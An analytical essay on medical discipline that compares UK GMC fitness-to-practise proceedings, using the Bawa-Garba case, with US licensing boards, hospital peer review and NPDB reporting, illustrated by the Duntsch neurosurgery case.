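The North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* lists 65,005 licensees and a record 3,938 cases opened during the year. The main allegation in just over half of those cases was substandard care, including poor prescribing. Quality of care was also the leading cause of adverse action by the board.

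*Variations by state in physician disciplinary actions by US medical licensure boards* (Harris and Byhoff, 2017) found a roughly fourfold difference between the states with the highest and lowest rates of disciplinary action. Differences in boards' budgets, standards of proof and willingness to act seem likelier explanations than a fourfold difference in how dangerous doctors are, though raw rates can't separate them. National totals, which the Federation of State Medical Boards compiles in *U.S. Medical Regulatory Trends and Actions*, need careful reading because one doctor can account for several actions, such as an emergency suspension, then probation, then an order restoring the full licence.

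Grant and Alfred (2007), in *Sanctions and recidivism*, followed doctors whom boards had disciplined in the 1990s. Enough were disciplined again that the researchers suggested boards should monitor such doctors more closely or rely less on rehabilitation. This is some evidence against lenient consent orders, but it is weaker than it looks because a doctor on probation has someone reading her charts. A board is therefore more likely to find her next failing than the same failing by an unmonitored colleague.

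### Fit to practise now

A single regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), covers all doctors in the UK. Mondaq's *An Overview Of The GMC Fitness To Practise Process For Doctors* describes how it handles complaints. The GMC sifts each complaint, then closes it, sends it to the doctor's employer or investigates. After an investigation, two case examiners, one a doctor and one not, decide whether there is a realistic prospect of proving the allegations and showing that the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired. If so, they can refer the case to a tribunal. In 2025 the GMC received 10,717 complaints from members of the public and 190 from employers. The case examiners referred 184 cases to a tribunal that year, according to Mondaq's *Press Round Up* (2026).

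Ninety per cent of the cases that reached a British tribunal in 2025 involved misconduct such as dishonesty, criminal convictions, or both, rather than clinical concerns. In North Carolina, by contrast, concerns about care were the main reason the medical board acted. The two figures cover different stages of the process, so they don't prove that British regulators are more forgiving of clinical error. Part of the difference may arise because the GMC can refer clinical concerns to employers.

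A tribunal first decides what happened, then whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired, and only then what to do about it. At the second step, the tribunal judges the doctor's fitness on the day of the hearing, using past conduct as evidence. In *Cohen v General Medical Council* (2008), the High Court told tribunals to consider whether the failing is easy to remedy, whether the doctor has remedied it, and whether it is highly unlikely to happen again. A doctor who made a bad mistake three years ago can therefore be fit to practise now.

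That assessment depends mostly on remediation and insight. Remediation means correcting whatever was deficient, for example by retraining in how to recognise sepsis. Insight means understanding what went wrong and why it mattered, so that the doctor would recognise the same situation if she met it again.

However, the Medical Act 1983 requires the GMC to maintain public confidence in the profession and uphold proper standards, as well as protect patients' safety. A tribunal can find a doctor impaired on either of the first two grounds alone, even if she is no danger to anyone, and this exception decided most of what happened to Bawa-Garba.

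The measures available are close to the American ones:

| Purpose | California | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Protect patients before the facts are settled | Interim suspension or restriction | Interim conditions or suspension, for up to 18 months at first |
| Let the doctor work within limits | Probation, often with a revocation on hold | Conditions, for up to three years |
| Stop the doctor for a time | Suspension, often as one term of probation | Suspension for up to 12 months, which a tribunal can review and extend |
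| Remove the doctor | Revocation, with a possible petition for reinstatement | Erasure from the register for at least five years |

A tribunal may make an interim order if it is necessary to protect the public, or is otherwise in the public interest or in the doctor's own interests. *Reforming the GMC*, by Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, describes these orders as precautionary and time-limited. A tribunal still needs a proper basis for one. In 2026 the High Court lifted interim conditions on a doctor who faced allegations about a private relationship. *High Court overturns GMC interim restrictions on doctor over private relationship allegations* (Fitness to Practise News, 2026) reports that the tribunal had not established a sufficient basis for the conditions and had made errors about the evidence and the law.

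### Jack Adcock's day in hospital

Jack Adcock was six and had Down's syndrome and a repaired heart defect. His family doctor sent him to Leicester Royal Infirmary on 18 February 2011 with vomiting, diarrhoea, shallow breathing and slightly blue lips. He was limp and unresponsive when he reached the children's assessment unit at about 10.15 a.m. Bawa-Garba, the most senior junior doctor on duty, diagnosed a stomach infection and dehydration, but Jack had pneumonia, which had caused septic shock. His heart failed at 7.45 that evening and he died at 9.20.

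In *Bawa-Garba v General Medical Council*, Burnett, Etherton and Rafferty (2018) summarised the prosecution's criticisms. An X-ray taken at 12.01 would have shown the pneumonia, but Bawa-Garba did not look at it until about 3.00. She did not get the results of her morning blood tests until about 4.15, and then did not act properly on clear signs of infection and failing organs. She mentioned Jack to the senior consultant at the 4.30 handover but said he was much better and had been bouncing about. When she spoke to the consultant again at 6.30, she raised no concerns.

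Much else went wrong around her. She had just come back from 14 months of maternity leave, and this was her first shift in an acute setting since then. She was covering the assessment unit, the emergency department and the ward, and worked 12 or 13 hours without a break. The hospital's computer system failed, which delayed the blood results and left her without the help of a more junior doctor. Between noon and three she was busy with other children, including a baby who needed a lumbar puncture. An agency nurse, Isabel Amaro, switched off Jack's oxygen monitor without telling Bawa-Garba and did not mention his high temperature. After Bawa-Garba prescribed antibiotics, the nurses took an hour to give them. Someone on the ward then gave Jack his usual heart medicine, enalapril, which may have contributed to his death, though the trial established that it was not the cause.

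The missing blood result explains why Dr Bawa-Garba lacked the numbers until the afternoon, but not what she told the consultant once she had them. Ouseley (2018), in *General Medical Council v Dr Bawa-Garba*, noted that nobody had suggested her training in sepsis was deficient, or that a doctor at her stage could not have been expected to cope with such a day. In her favour, a defence expert had testified that Jack's symptoms were subtle and incomplete, and Jack had visibly improved after receiving fluids.

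Prosecutors told Bawa-Garba in 2012 that they would not charge her, but they reviewed the case after an inquest in 2013 and told her in December 2014 that they would. The trial judge directed the jury that, to convict her, they had to find her conduct "truly exceptionally bad". In November 2015 the jury convicted her and Amaro of gross negligence manslaughter and acquitted the ward sister. The judge gave Bawa-Garba a two-year suspended sentence, saying he had no evidence that she had neglected Jack through laziness or selfishness.

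Bawa-Garba kept working for the hospital until her conviction and treated patients for much of that time. That work turned out to be the most useful evidence in the case. If her employer had suspended her in 2011, nobody could later have shown that she was safe.

### Two courts and one verdict

In February 2017, a tribunal of one doctor and two lay members found Bawa-Garba's fitness to practise impaired, only on the ground of maintaining public confidence and standards. It accepted that she had corrected her clinical failings and had worked safely for almost four years, and it put the risk of her suddenly falling below standard as "no higher than for any other reasonably competent doctor". That June it suspended her for 12 months. The GMC wanted her removed from the register and appealed under section 40A of the Medical Act, which allows it to challenge a tribunal's decision as too lenient.

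The High Court struck Bawa-Garba off the medical register in January 2018. Ouseley, who gave the main judgment, held that the jury's verdict bound the tribunal. The jury had heard about most of the problems on the ward and had still found her failings truly exceptionally bad. He thought the tribunal had used the same problems to reach a milder view of its own without saying so. He accepted that they could reduce her culpability, but not below the level the jury had found. He held that suspension would maintain public confidence only in "rather stronger circumstances" than these, given how bad her failings were and that a child had died sooner because of them.

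The Court of Appeal restored the suspension in August. Burnett and colleagues did not dispute the verdict or the phrase "truly exceptionally bad", but they disagreed with the High Court about how much the verdict had settled. The jury had only to decide whether Bawa-Garba's own failings were bad enough to be criminal and had contributed significantly to the death or its timing. The judge had told the jurors to put aside any feelings that the hospital was at fault, and both sides had agreed not to show them the hospital's own report on its failings. The tribunal had to decide what would protect the public in future, so the state of the ward was relevant. The court added that some cases of gross negligence are much worse than others, and that the tribunal could take the circumstances into account, as the trial judge had in giving her a conspicuously light sentence.

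Both courts said there was no presumption that a doctor convicted of this offence must be erased, but the appeal judges concluded that Ouseley had applied one anyway. If serious harm through incompetence leads to erasure unless the doctor has sufficiently strong reasons against it, erasure is the starting point and she has to argue against it. Under the appeal judges' approach, the tribunal weighs everything without a starting point, and a court may intervene only if the tribunal made an error of principle or reached a decision outside the reasonable range. A 12-month suspension was within that range.

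The Court of Appeal has the stronger argument. The verdict established how far Bawa-Garba fell below the required standard on one day in 2011, and it's weak evidence of whether patients would be safe with her in 2017. But Ouseley's position is more reasonable than many doctors acknowledged. He accepted that she was now safe, and the finding of impairment wasn't based on risk. If public confidence is a separate objective from patient safety, evidence of safe practice isn't enough to meet it.

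Nobody measured public confidence. Both courts referred to a reasonable and informed member of the public and came to opposite conclusions about what such a person would think. The test also makes the sanction depend partly on the outcome. Bawa-Garba's lawyer had argued that equally serious failings on another day, with the hospital's safety nets working, might have led to no proceedings at all. Ouseley saw "force in that point" but held that it did not reduce her responsibility. A just-culture reviewer would start from the tribunal's finding that her conduct was neither deliberate nor reckless, and would want the same response whether or not the child had lived. Neither court could set the death aside in this way, because they were judging public confidence in light of a manslaughter conviction, which required a death.

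### A staged return

Bawa-Garba did not go back to work that August. The original tribunal had required a review before the suspension ended, partly because she had been away from patients for so long. In December 2018 a review tribunal extended the suspension by six months. In April 2019 another let her return to work under two years of conditions, including close supervision. In 2021 a tribunal found that she could practise without restrictions.

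That was almost six years after the conviction. Consultants who worked with her gave evidence that her skills were sound in 2015, but by 2019 the concern was that she was out of practice. The suspension was meant to preserve the profession's reputation, but it had helped create a real doubt about her competence, which then justified keeping the restrictions longer. Supervised work from 2017 would have avoided some of this, but the tribunal had rejected conditions on her registration as an alternative to suspension.

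### Insight and the doctor who says she is right

The tribunal's second reason for ordering the review was that it could not conclude that Bawa-Garba had complete insight, because she had not given evidence herself. It did believe her supervisor, Dr Cusack, who had met her every two weeks at first and regularly after that, and who testified that she had reflected deeply.

Critics object that requiring insight punishes people for defending themselves. Under the GMC's guidance at the time, as Ouseley summarised it, a lack of insight was an aggravating factor and was likely where a doctor refused to apologise or accept her mistakes. In the High Court, the GMC's barrister suggested that a guilty plea and an apology were among the things that might have made Bawa-Garba's case exceptional. So a doctor who believes she is innocent can either say so and risk seeming to lack insight, or confess to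 something she doesn't believe she did. A confession can also be used against her, as Vaught found when her board and the courts relied on her admission.

A tribunal can reply that a doctor's insight into an error is evidence about the risk she poses. A doctor who gave a child ten times the right dose and insists that the dose was correct will probably give it again. It would be absurd for the tribunal to ignore her insistence because it was part of her defence.

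But a doctor can dispute what happened and still understand why it would matter. Suppose another doctor says she prescribed antibiotics at noon, and the tribunal finds that she did so at three. She may still be able to explain what a three-hour delay does to a child with sepsis, and which checks she now makes. Her denial shows that she remembers the day differently, or perhaps that she is lying, but it isn't good evidence that she would be slow next time.

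English judges have moved towards this view. In *Emmanuel Towuaghantse v General Medical Council*, Mostyn (2021) held that it was unfair to expose a doctor to a heavier sanction for robustly defending himself, and that tribunals should normally judge his capacity to remediate on other evidence, unless they had found blatant dishonesty. In *Sawati v General Medical Council* (2022), the High Court said that before counting a rejected defence against a doctor, a tribunal should consider, among other things, whether anything else shows a lack of insight, and whether the defence was itself a deception or accused others of lying.

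This answers much of the objection, provided that tribunals follow it. Some unfairness remains, because insight is easy to fake. Mondaq's guide for doctors advises them to work with a lawyer on their response to the GMC's allegations, and lists reflections among the response's usual contents. A well-advised doctor may sound more insightful than a safer one who prepared alone. It is harder to rehearse what a supervisor sees over several years, so it is odd that the tribunal wanted to hear from Bawa-Garba when it already had Cusack's evidence.

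### The reflective notes

Doctors reacted angrily to the erasure. Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, reported that hundreds had written to the GMC, warning that its actions would criminalise clinical error and make patients less safe. The Health Secretary publicly voiced concern the morning after the judgment, according to 7BR's *GMC v Dr Bawa-Garba* (2018). Taylor and Reynolds, in *Tragedy heaped upon tragedy*, mention a historic vote of no confidence in the GMC. New Law Journal (2018) reported that thousands of doctors supported Bawa-Garba because they feared her treatment would discourage others from being honest about mistakes.

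Much of that fear concerned Bawa-Garba's reflective notes. Trainee doctors in the UK keep an electronic portfolio in which they write about cases, including ones that went badly, to learn from them. A story spread that prosecutors had used her reflections to convict her, but the Medical Protection Society, which defended her, said that her portfolio had not been part of the evidence before the jury.

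The underlying worry was still sound, because no law made reflective notes confidential from a court, which could order a doctor to hand them over. A trainee who stopped writing frankly after January 2018 had misunderstood the case but was right about her legal position. The rumour probably affected reporting as much as the facts did, because people decide what to write down based on what they believe will happen to it.

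The government asked Sir Norman Williams, a surgeon, to review how the law on gross negligence manslaughter applied to health care. His report of June 2018 recommended a clearer statement of when negligence becomes criminal, more consistent investigations and better expert evidence. It also recommended that regulators lose any power to demand a doctor's reflective notes for a fitness-to-practise investigation. It did not propose to keep the notes from criminal courts, which doctors are less likely to face but fear more. There is a case for letting courts see the notes, because families and juries have a claim to relevant evidence after a death, but it means that no one can honestly promise a trainee that her notes will stay private.

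Surveys of doctors who have faced complaints bear on this only indirectly. The largest is by Bourne and colleagues (2015), *The impact of complaints procedures on the welfare, health and clinical practise of 7926 doctors in the UK*. Among doctors with a current or recent complaint, 16.9 per cent reported moderate or severe depression, rising to 26.3 per cent among those referred to the GMC. More than 80 per cent of respondents reported "hedging", such as ordering tests they thought unnecessary, and nearly half reported avoiding difficult patients or procedures.

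Like the surveys of nurses about the Vaught case, these answers don't show that anyone stopped reporting, and only about 8 per cent of the doctors invited responded. The survey also predates the erasure, and depression may make errors and complaints more likely as well as result from them. The results do make the fear more believable, since doctors who order unnecessary tests to protect themselves might well leave a sentence out of a portfolio if they don't have to include it.

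### The GMC's right of appeal in 2026

Williams also recommended that the GMC lose its section 40A right to appeal against tribunal decisions, the power it had used against Bawa-Garba. The government said in June 2018 that it would support this, but the GMC still has the power and uses it.

In March 2026 the government reversed its position. *Mann recommendations agreed in consultation on GMC overhaul* (2026), its announcement of a draft law to replace most of the Medical Act, proposed that the GMC keep the right. The GMC and the Professional Standards Authority (PSA), which oversees all the health regulators, would also gain powers to challenge interim decisions. The proposals came from Lord Mann's review of antisemitism and other racism in the health service. The government complained that regulators had been too slow to act against doctors who used racist language.

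Doctors and other experts told Pulse that letting the GMC keep its right of appeal was "profoundly concerning". In June the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, threatened legal action over the consultation in a letter before claim (BMA, 2026). The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) argued that the PSA should take over the appeals. Medical Protection agreed that a separate check already exists, and noted that the PSA had won 88 per cent of its appeals since 2016, against 70 per cent for the GMC. Those percentages don't show that the GMC's extra appeals are worthless, because a body that brings only its strongest cases will win a larger share of them. But the Bawa-Garba case supports giving the appeals to the PSA alone. The PSA intervened in the Court of Appeal, which adopted its argument that juries and tribunals answer different questions. If only the PSA had held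 the right of appeal, the case might never have reached the High Court.

The best argument for the GMC's power to appeal tribunal decisions comes from cases unlike Bawa-Garba's. Solicitors Journal's *GMC v Sathyanath* (2026) describes a tribunal that cleared a general practitioner of impairment after he had touched a patient's pubic area during an examination. That decision would have stood if the GMC had not appealed. The High Court ruled that the tribunal had asked the wrong question and overlooked important expert evidence, and proposed to send the case to a new panel.

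Regulators often learn of clinical errors from the doctors who made them, but they learn of misconduct of this sort, like the racism that concerned Lord Mann, mainly from other people. Parliament could therefore protect candour where it matters most by letting the GMC appeal in misconduct cases and leaving clinical error cases to the PSA. The boundary between the two categories would cause disputes, and a doctor who falsified notes after an error would fall into both.

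The GMC (2026) had expected the government to put a revised draft before the UK's legislatures in the autumn. Instead, the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) and the Scottish Government opened a second consultation on 3 December, specifically on oversight of fitness-to-practise decisions. DHSC's *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026) gives 11 February 2027 as the closing date.

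## Hospital peer review, supervised practice and the Duntsch case

A medical board usually acts on a doctor's licence, months or years after an error. A hospital can act the same day, and can bar a surgeon from one type of operation while letting her continue with others. In the United States, doctors mostly make these judgements through peer review, examining a colleague's care and recommending whether the hospital should continue, limit or end her privileges. Critics accuse peer reviewers of protecting dangerous colleagues, and of driving out competent ones who compete with them or complain about the hospital. The best-known example of the first failing is Christopher Duntsch, a Texas neurosurgeon who kept injuring patients after colleagues had seen how badly he operated.

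### Privileges and routine monitoring

When a surgeon applies for privileges, the medical staff (the hospital's doctors, acting as a body) check her licence, training and current competence, and the governing body decides. Many hospitals follow rules from the Joint Commission, a private organisation whose accreditation can help a hospital qualify for Medicare. For 2026 it cut its hospital requirements from 1,551 to 774, according to Vargas (2026), in *Joint Commission Update 2026*. The main rules on privileges survived under new numbers, and the Joint Commission now requires the following:

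| Requirement | What the hospital must do |
|---|---|
| Ongoing review (MS.18.02.03) | Collect data that each department chooses, and use them to continue, limit or revoke privileges |
| Focused review (MS.18.02.01) | Monitor every newly granted privilege, and define what else triggers monitoring |
| Reported concerns (MS.18.03.01) | Investigate concerns about a doctor's practice in a uniform way |
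| Fair hearing (MS.18.04.01) | Offer a hearing before a committee that includes impartial peers, and an appeal |
| Temporary privileges (MS.17.04.01) | Check competence and the national data bank first; allow a new applicant no more than 120 days |

Privileges last up to three years, and ongoing review is supposed to reveal problems before a doctor's privileges come up for renewal. For a spine surgeon, useful data might include infections, unplanned second operations and new nerve damage, but inspectors often find much less useful data. Vargas reports that many hospitals judged every specialty on measures such as length of stay and whether doctors completed their records, and some had no data at all when they renewed a doctor's privileges. A surgeon who puts screws in the wrong place could still score well on those measures.

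### Focused review with a proctor

Focused review is closer scrutiny of one doctor's work for a limited time. It begins as soon as the hospital grants any new privilege, however experienced the doctor, and can also follow a single incident or a worrying trend. The hospital must decide in advance what will trigger a review, how to set its length and when to bring in an outside monitor, but the Joint Commission doesn't prescribe how many cases a review must cover.

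Suppose two of a surgeon's patients develop leaks after bowel operations within a month. Her hospital might require a proctor, an experienced bowel surgeon, to watch her next five bowel operations. The proctor scores each one against a written checklist, and the department chair reads the scores. If they are good, the requirement ends. If they show a specific weakness, she may need retraining and another five supervised cases. If they are poor, the hospital may withdraw her privilege to perform bowel operations while letting her continue to repair hernias.

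The proctor can watch in the operating room, approve each case beforehand or read the records afterwards. Reading records is cheapest, but it can't protect the patient during the operation and relies partly on the surgeon's own account. A proctor in the room helps only if everyone knows beforehand whether he may stop the operation or take over. At a small hospital, the only person qualified to watch may be the surgeon's business partner or rival, which is a good reason to pay for an outsider.

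As in Bawa-Garba's case, continued work also produces evidence, which a suspension can't. The hospital would learn more about this surgeon from five well-observed bowel operations than from a five-month suspension.

### Summary suspension and the 1986 Act

When even one more operation is too great a risk, a hospital official such as a department chair can impose a summary suspension, a precautionary order that immediately stops a doctor from practising. A committee then confirms, changes or lifts the order.

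Doctors who do this to a colleague may fear that she will sue them. The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 reduces that fear by protecting them from damages. The immunity provision, which appears as the U.S. Code's *42 USC 11111*, covers the review body, its members and staff, and anyone who assists it. The U.S. Code's *Title 42* sets four conditions for it:

1. The reviewers reasonably believed that they were furthering quality health care.
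2. They made a reasonable effort to obtain the facts.
3. They gave the doctor adequate notice and a hearing, or other procedures that were fair in the circumstances.
4. After doing all this, they reasonably believed that the facts warranted the action.

Courts presume that reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor shows that they probably did not. A doctor who sues in bad faith or on frivolous grounds and loses may have to pay the other side's legal costs.

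A hospital is sure to satisfy the notice and hearing condition if it follows the steps in the Act. It tells the doctor what action it proposes and why, gives her at least 30 days to ask for a hearing, and schedules the hearing at least 30 days after telling her the date. She may bring a lawyer, call and cross-examine witnesses, and submit a written statement. The person or panel hearing the case must not be in direct economic competition with her.

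These steps are too slow for an emergency, so the Act has two exceptions. A hospital can suspend or restrict privileges for up to 14 days without a hearing while it investigates whether to act. It can also suspend a doctor immediately if failing to do so "may result in an imminent danger to the health of any individual", as long as notice and a hearing or other adequate procedures follow. The word "may" means that a department chair doesn't have to prove the danger first, which would often require waiting for another injury.

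### The thirty-day line

In return for this protection, hospitals must report to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a federal record that other hospitals check when a doctor applies for privileges. NPDB's *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions* explains that a hospital must report a doctor or dentist when a professional review restricts her privileges for more than 30 days. It must also report her if she surrenders them while under investigation, or in exchange for the hospital not investigating. A copy of the report goes to the state licensing board. Reports on nurses are optional.

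The threshold gives both sides a reason to end a restriction by day 30. A report can follow the doctor to every hospital she applies to, and a doctor with that much to lose is more likely to hire a lawyer. The timing of hearings adds to the pressure. If a hospital suspends a surgeon on 1 March and tells her that day when her hearing will be, the earliest date under the standard steps is 31 March. By then the suspension is in its thirty-first day and the hospital must report it, although nobody has heard her side. (The hospital has to void the report if the reviewing committee later cancels the suspension.)

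The reporting rules also give hospitals an incentive to choose weaker forms of proctoring. A hospital must report the arrangement to the data bank if, for more than 30 days, the surgeon can't operate without the proctor's presence or approval. It doesn't report a proctor who only reads records afterwards, or the routine proctoring of newcomers. Whether a surgeon is reported also depends on how often they operate. A surgeon who has to complete ten supervised cases and operates three times a week will finish in under four weeks and avoid a report, while one who operates once a week will be reported.

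In 2017 a federal court ruled that a proctoring restriction did not have to be reported to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) because it might not have taken more than 30 days. AHRA's *The National Practitioner Data Bank Guidebook Provides Clarity on Reportable Events* connects that ruling to the NPDB's revised 2018 guidance, and JD Supra describes the revision as an attempt to counteract the ruling. The NPDB now counts the days a restriction actually lasts, regardless of how long the hospital expected it to last.

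Resignation offers other ways out:

- A doctor who resigns to avoid an investigation need not appear in the data bank, according to Hall Render's *New NPDB Guidance* (2019), if the hospital hasn't promised anything in return.
- Nor must a hospital report one who resigns during a routine review of all its doctors, as NPDB's *Q&A* confirms.
- Temporary privileges that expire during an investigation, with no possibility of renewal, also leave NPDB with nothing to record.

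The NPDB tries to limit these by treating an investigation as open from the moment a hospital begins an inquiry into a particular doctor, even if she doesn't know about it. An agreement not to use her privileges during the investigation can also be reportable.

Hospitals report very little. Public Citizen, a consumer group, calculated in 2009 that almost half of US hospitals had never reported a privileges action to the data bank in its first 17 years. The government had expected about 5,000 such reports a year, but hospitals had sent about 650. Some of the hospitals that never reported are small and may have had nothing to report, but that can't plausibly explain why almost half of all hospitals never did.

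The number of restrictions that hospitals deliberately keep to 30 days or less is much harder to estimate, because those restrictions never reach the data bank. An estimate would require the hospitals' own records of every restriction, long or short. If hospitals were avoiding the threshold, many restrictions would last 28, 29 or 30 days and few would last 31 or 32. There doesn't appear to be a published count of this kind, so how often hospitals act on the clear incentive to avoid reporting is unknown.

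The penalty for not reporting is also weak. A hospital that has substantially failed to report can lose its immunity for three years, but only after a federal investigation, a chance to correct the failure and an opportunity for a hearing. Losing the immunity would matter little to a hospital that never disciplines anyone.

There is a reasonable case for some reporting threshold. If every suspension produced a permanent report, department chairs might hesitate to suspend anyone on suspicion, which is when a quick suspension is most useful. It would be better to base reporting on what the review found. If a committee concludes that a surgeon's care was substandard and limits her privileges because of it, the next hospital should know, even if the limit lasted three weeks. Some committees would then avoid reaching conclusions, but that is harder to do after a patient has died than keeping a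 suspension to 30 days.

### Five operations at Baylor

Duntsch was operating at Baylor Regional Medical Center of Plano, near Dallas, by December 2011. *Christopher Daniel Duntsch v. The State of Texas* (Lang, 2018), the appeal court's majority opinion, recounts what witnesses told a criminal jury about his patients.

Duntsch's first operation on Mary Efurd that month caused no new injury. On 30 December he operated on Robert Passmore's back. Mark Hoyle, the vascular surgeon who had made the opening, physically stopped the operation because Duntsch couldn't see through the blood and was right on top of the spinal cord. Hoyle told Duntsch he was dangerous and cancelled three other operations they had booked together. Passmore now limps and is incontinent. On 11 January Duntsch operated on Barry Morguloff, who can no longer walk without a brace and cane. Randall Kirby, a vascular surgeon who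 was in the room, thought the operation was about the easiest a spine surgeon performs and that Duntsch was working at the level of a first- or second-year trainee.

On 2 February, Duntsch operated on the neck of Jerry Summers, a friend since school. Summers lost 1,900 ml of blood, when 150 to 200 ml is typical, and the surgery left him permanently unable to move his arms or legs. An intensive-care nurse then reported that Summers said he and Duntsch had taken cocaine and heroin. The peer review committee sent Duntsch for a drug evaluation and asked him not to schedule any surgery for two weeks. Duntsch tested negative. About three weeks later he asked to return, and the hospital agreed, although an outside review of Summers's surgery was still unfinished. The committee asked him to do only minor procedures. On 12 March he operated on his next patient, Kellie Martin, and she bled to death.

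Faulting Baylor for not stopping Duntsch in December would be hindsight. Surgeons sometimes injure nerves, and Hoyle's alarm would have seemed less striking to someone who had heard only about Passmore. The decision after Summers is much harder to defend. Joseph Sample, who chaired the committee, testified that its members already believed Duntsch had failed to recognise the complications and might have performed an inadequate second operation. The drug test couldn't show whether he could operate safely, and the hospital lifted the restriction before the reviewer who might have determined that had finished.

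Limiting Duntsch to minor procedures didn't help either. That restriction suits a surgeon who is competent at simple operations but not complex ones, and Kirby had seen Duntsch struggle with a simple one. An expert witness described the operation planned for Martin as the most common in spine surgery, with a death rate below one in 10,000. A proctor with authority to take over would have addressed the problem his colleagues had seen.

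### A resignation and a clean letter

After Martin's death, Baylor's medical executive committee found Duntsch at fault in both her case and Summers's, and recommended reporting the incidents to the Texas Medical Board. About a month later he asked to operate again, and the hospital told him he would never operate there again. He resigned on 20 April. Sample agreed at the trial that Baylor had not taken away Duntsch's privileges and that Duntsch left with a letter that "did not indicate he had any problems".

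Dallas Medical Center was looking for spine surgeons. Its chief executive, Raji Kumar, testified that Duntsch told her he was leaving Baylor over politics and had one complication there. Baylor, she said, gave him "a clean slate". Around 20 July, Dallas Medical Center granted him temporary privileges, and he scheduled three operations for his first week.

Duntsch operated on Floella Brown on 24 July. By 6.30 the next morning she was unresponsive, and she later died of a stroke that an expert traced to the surgery. At 7.44 that morning Duntsch began an elective operation on Efurd, who had returned to him because she was still in pain. Several people in the room told him the hardware was in the wrong place. He cut off one of her nerve roots and left an implant in muscle beside her spine. Staff took their concerns to the director of surgery the next day, and the hospital revoked his privileges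 on 27 July.

On 31 August, Baylor answered a request from Dallas Medical Center by disclosing that Duntsch's care of Summers and Martin had fallen below standard. Dallas Medical Center had needed this information in July and had worked it out for itself five weeks before Baylor replied.

Under the current guidance of the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), it is hard to see how Baylor could have avoided reporting Duntsch, though the guidance was less explicit in 2012. Laura Beil, who investigated the case for ProPublica in 2018, wrote that Baylor had no duty to report because Duntsch had left voluntarily and his leave had lasted less than 31 days. His first break from surgery did last about three weeks, but he resigned 39 days after Martin's death without having gone back. If Baylor's investigation was still open, the resignation was reportable regardless of how long he had been on leave.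 If Baylor had closed the investigation by refusing to let him operate again, that refusal was a restriction with no end date, so it would not have been exempt as a short one. The state board would also have received a copy of the report that spring.

Under today's rules, a hospital might still have granted Duntsch temporary privileges. The Joint Commission requires hospitals to confirm that an applicant has never involuntarily lost membership or privileges elsewhere, but Duntsch had resigned. Hospitals must also query the data bank, which contains only what other hospitals have reported. But Dallas Medical Center would have had to begin focused review with his first operation, and an experienced spine surgeon who watched him operate on Brown might well have stopped him from operating on Efurd the next morning.

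### Eleven months to a suspension

Robert Henderson, the surgeon who tried to repair Efurd's spine, found the damage so bad that he wondered whether Duntsch was a real surgeon. He sent Duntsch's photograph to the man named as Duntsch's fellowship director, who confirmed having trained him. Henderson then reported Duntsch to the Texas Medical Board.

The board suspended Duntsch's licence in June 2013, about eleven months after Dallas Medical Center had revoked his privileges. At the trial, Henderson remembered the gap as two years. CBS News' *Plano Doctor Suspended After Two Patient Deaths* reports that the board relied on his treatment of four patients between January 2012 and June 2013. He had left a surgical sponge inside one of them. The dates show that he was still treating patients almost until the board acted.

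The Texas Observer's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* (2013) found that the board had been looking for grounds to suspend Duntsch since the summer of 2012. In 2003 the legislature had given the board the power to suspend a dangerous doctor without a hearing, but a board staff member said that one terrible operation wasn't enough and that the board needed evidence of a pattern. There was a pattern by late July 2012, when six of Duntsch's patients had died or suffered lasting injuries in under seven months, but the evidence was scattered across the files of two hospitals and the memories of people who had worked with him. Hospitals report to the data bank so that somebody can combine such evidence. The missing report misled the next employer and also meant that the board had to establish the pattern from scratch.

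A fair reviewer would ask how many of Duntsch's operations went well. Carlos Bagley, a neurosurgeon who testified for the defence, pointed out that he didn't know how many Duntsch had performed in total. Kimberly Morgan, who assisted Duntsch until about May 2012, said she had taken part in ten to twenty. Even if Duntsch had performed several times that many, the rate of disaster would have been extraordinarily high for operations that Bagley considered low-risk.

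The criminal case depended on what Duntsch knew. According to TDCAA (2017), the journal of the Texas prosecutors' association, prosecutors believed they could prove recklessness. They chose the offence of injuring an elderly person partly because it let the jury consider several states of mind. The jurors found that he had injured Efurd intentionally or knowingly. They sentenced him to life imprisonment (Insurance Journal, 2017). A majority of the appeal court upheld the conviction. Schenck (2018), dissenting, noted that both sides regarded it as a test case for applying this law to medicine.

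Duntsch's lawyers argued that he was unskilled rather than cruel, and that he kept hoping the next operation would go better. That matters a great deal in deciding whether to imprison him for life, but hardly at all in deciding whether to let him operate, because the defence's description of him is as strong a reason to withdraw his privileges as the prosecution's. Baylor could have kept him out of the operating room without deciding whether he was reckless.

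### Rivals and whistleblowers

Other spine surgeons are the people best able to judge a spine surgeon, but they may also be competing for his patients. This conflict of interest can badly distort peer review, as it did in the case of Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon. Patrick turned down a partnership in the town's main clinic and set up his own practice. Doctors from the clinic later helped lead proceedings to end his privileges at the only hospital in town. He resigned before the hospital could decide, and sued the doctors for using peer review to suppress competition. A jury agreed with him, and in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988) the Supreme Court held that Oregon's regulation of peer review did not shield the doctors from federal antitrust law.

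By then Congress had passed the 1986 Act, partly because verdicts like Patrick's might frighten honest reviewers. The Act had a large effect on later claims, such as Lawrence Poliner's. In 1998 a Dallas hospital told Poliner, a cardiologist, to stop performing heart catheterisations while it reviewed his cases, or face suspension. The restriction lasted about four weeks. Poliner argued that competitors were behind it, and a jury awarded him more than $360 million. The trial judge reduced the award, and in *Poliner v. Texas Health Systems* (2008) a federal appeals court threw out what remained. It held that the Act's test was whether the reviewers' belief was objectively reasonable, so their motives didn't matter.

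That is the right rule for protecting patients. If a rival correctly reports that a surgeon is maiming people, the hospital should act on it, whatever the rival's motive. The rule works less well for a competent doctor whose enemies have gone through her files. Almost any busy surgeon has some poor outcomes, and a reviewer who looks only at hers can build a case that seems reasonable. The Act keeps direct competitors off the hearing panel, but it doesn't stop them from making the complaint or choosing which charts are reviewed.

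Whistleblowers face the same danger. The Joint Commission requires hospitals to let staff report failures without retaliation, but says this is compatible with holding people accountable for negligent errors. A hospital that wants to silence a doctor who complains about staffing could therefore look for negligence in her cases. One protection would be to mix her charts with those of colleagues who do the same work, remove the names, and ask an outside reviewer to judge them all. This applies Reason's substitution test to real colleagues. If her work is no worse than theirs, the hospital would have to explain why it chose her.

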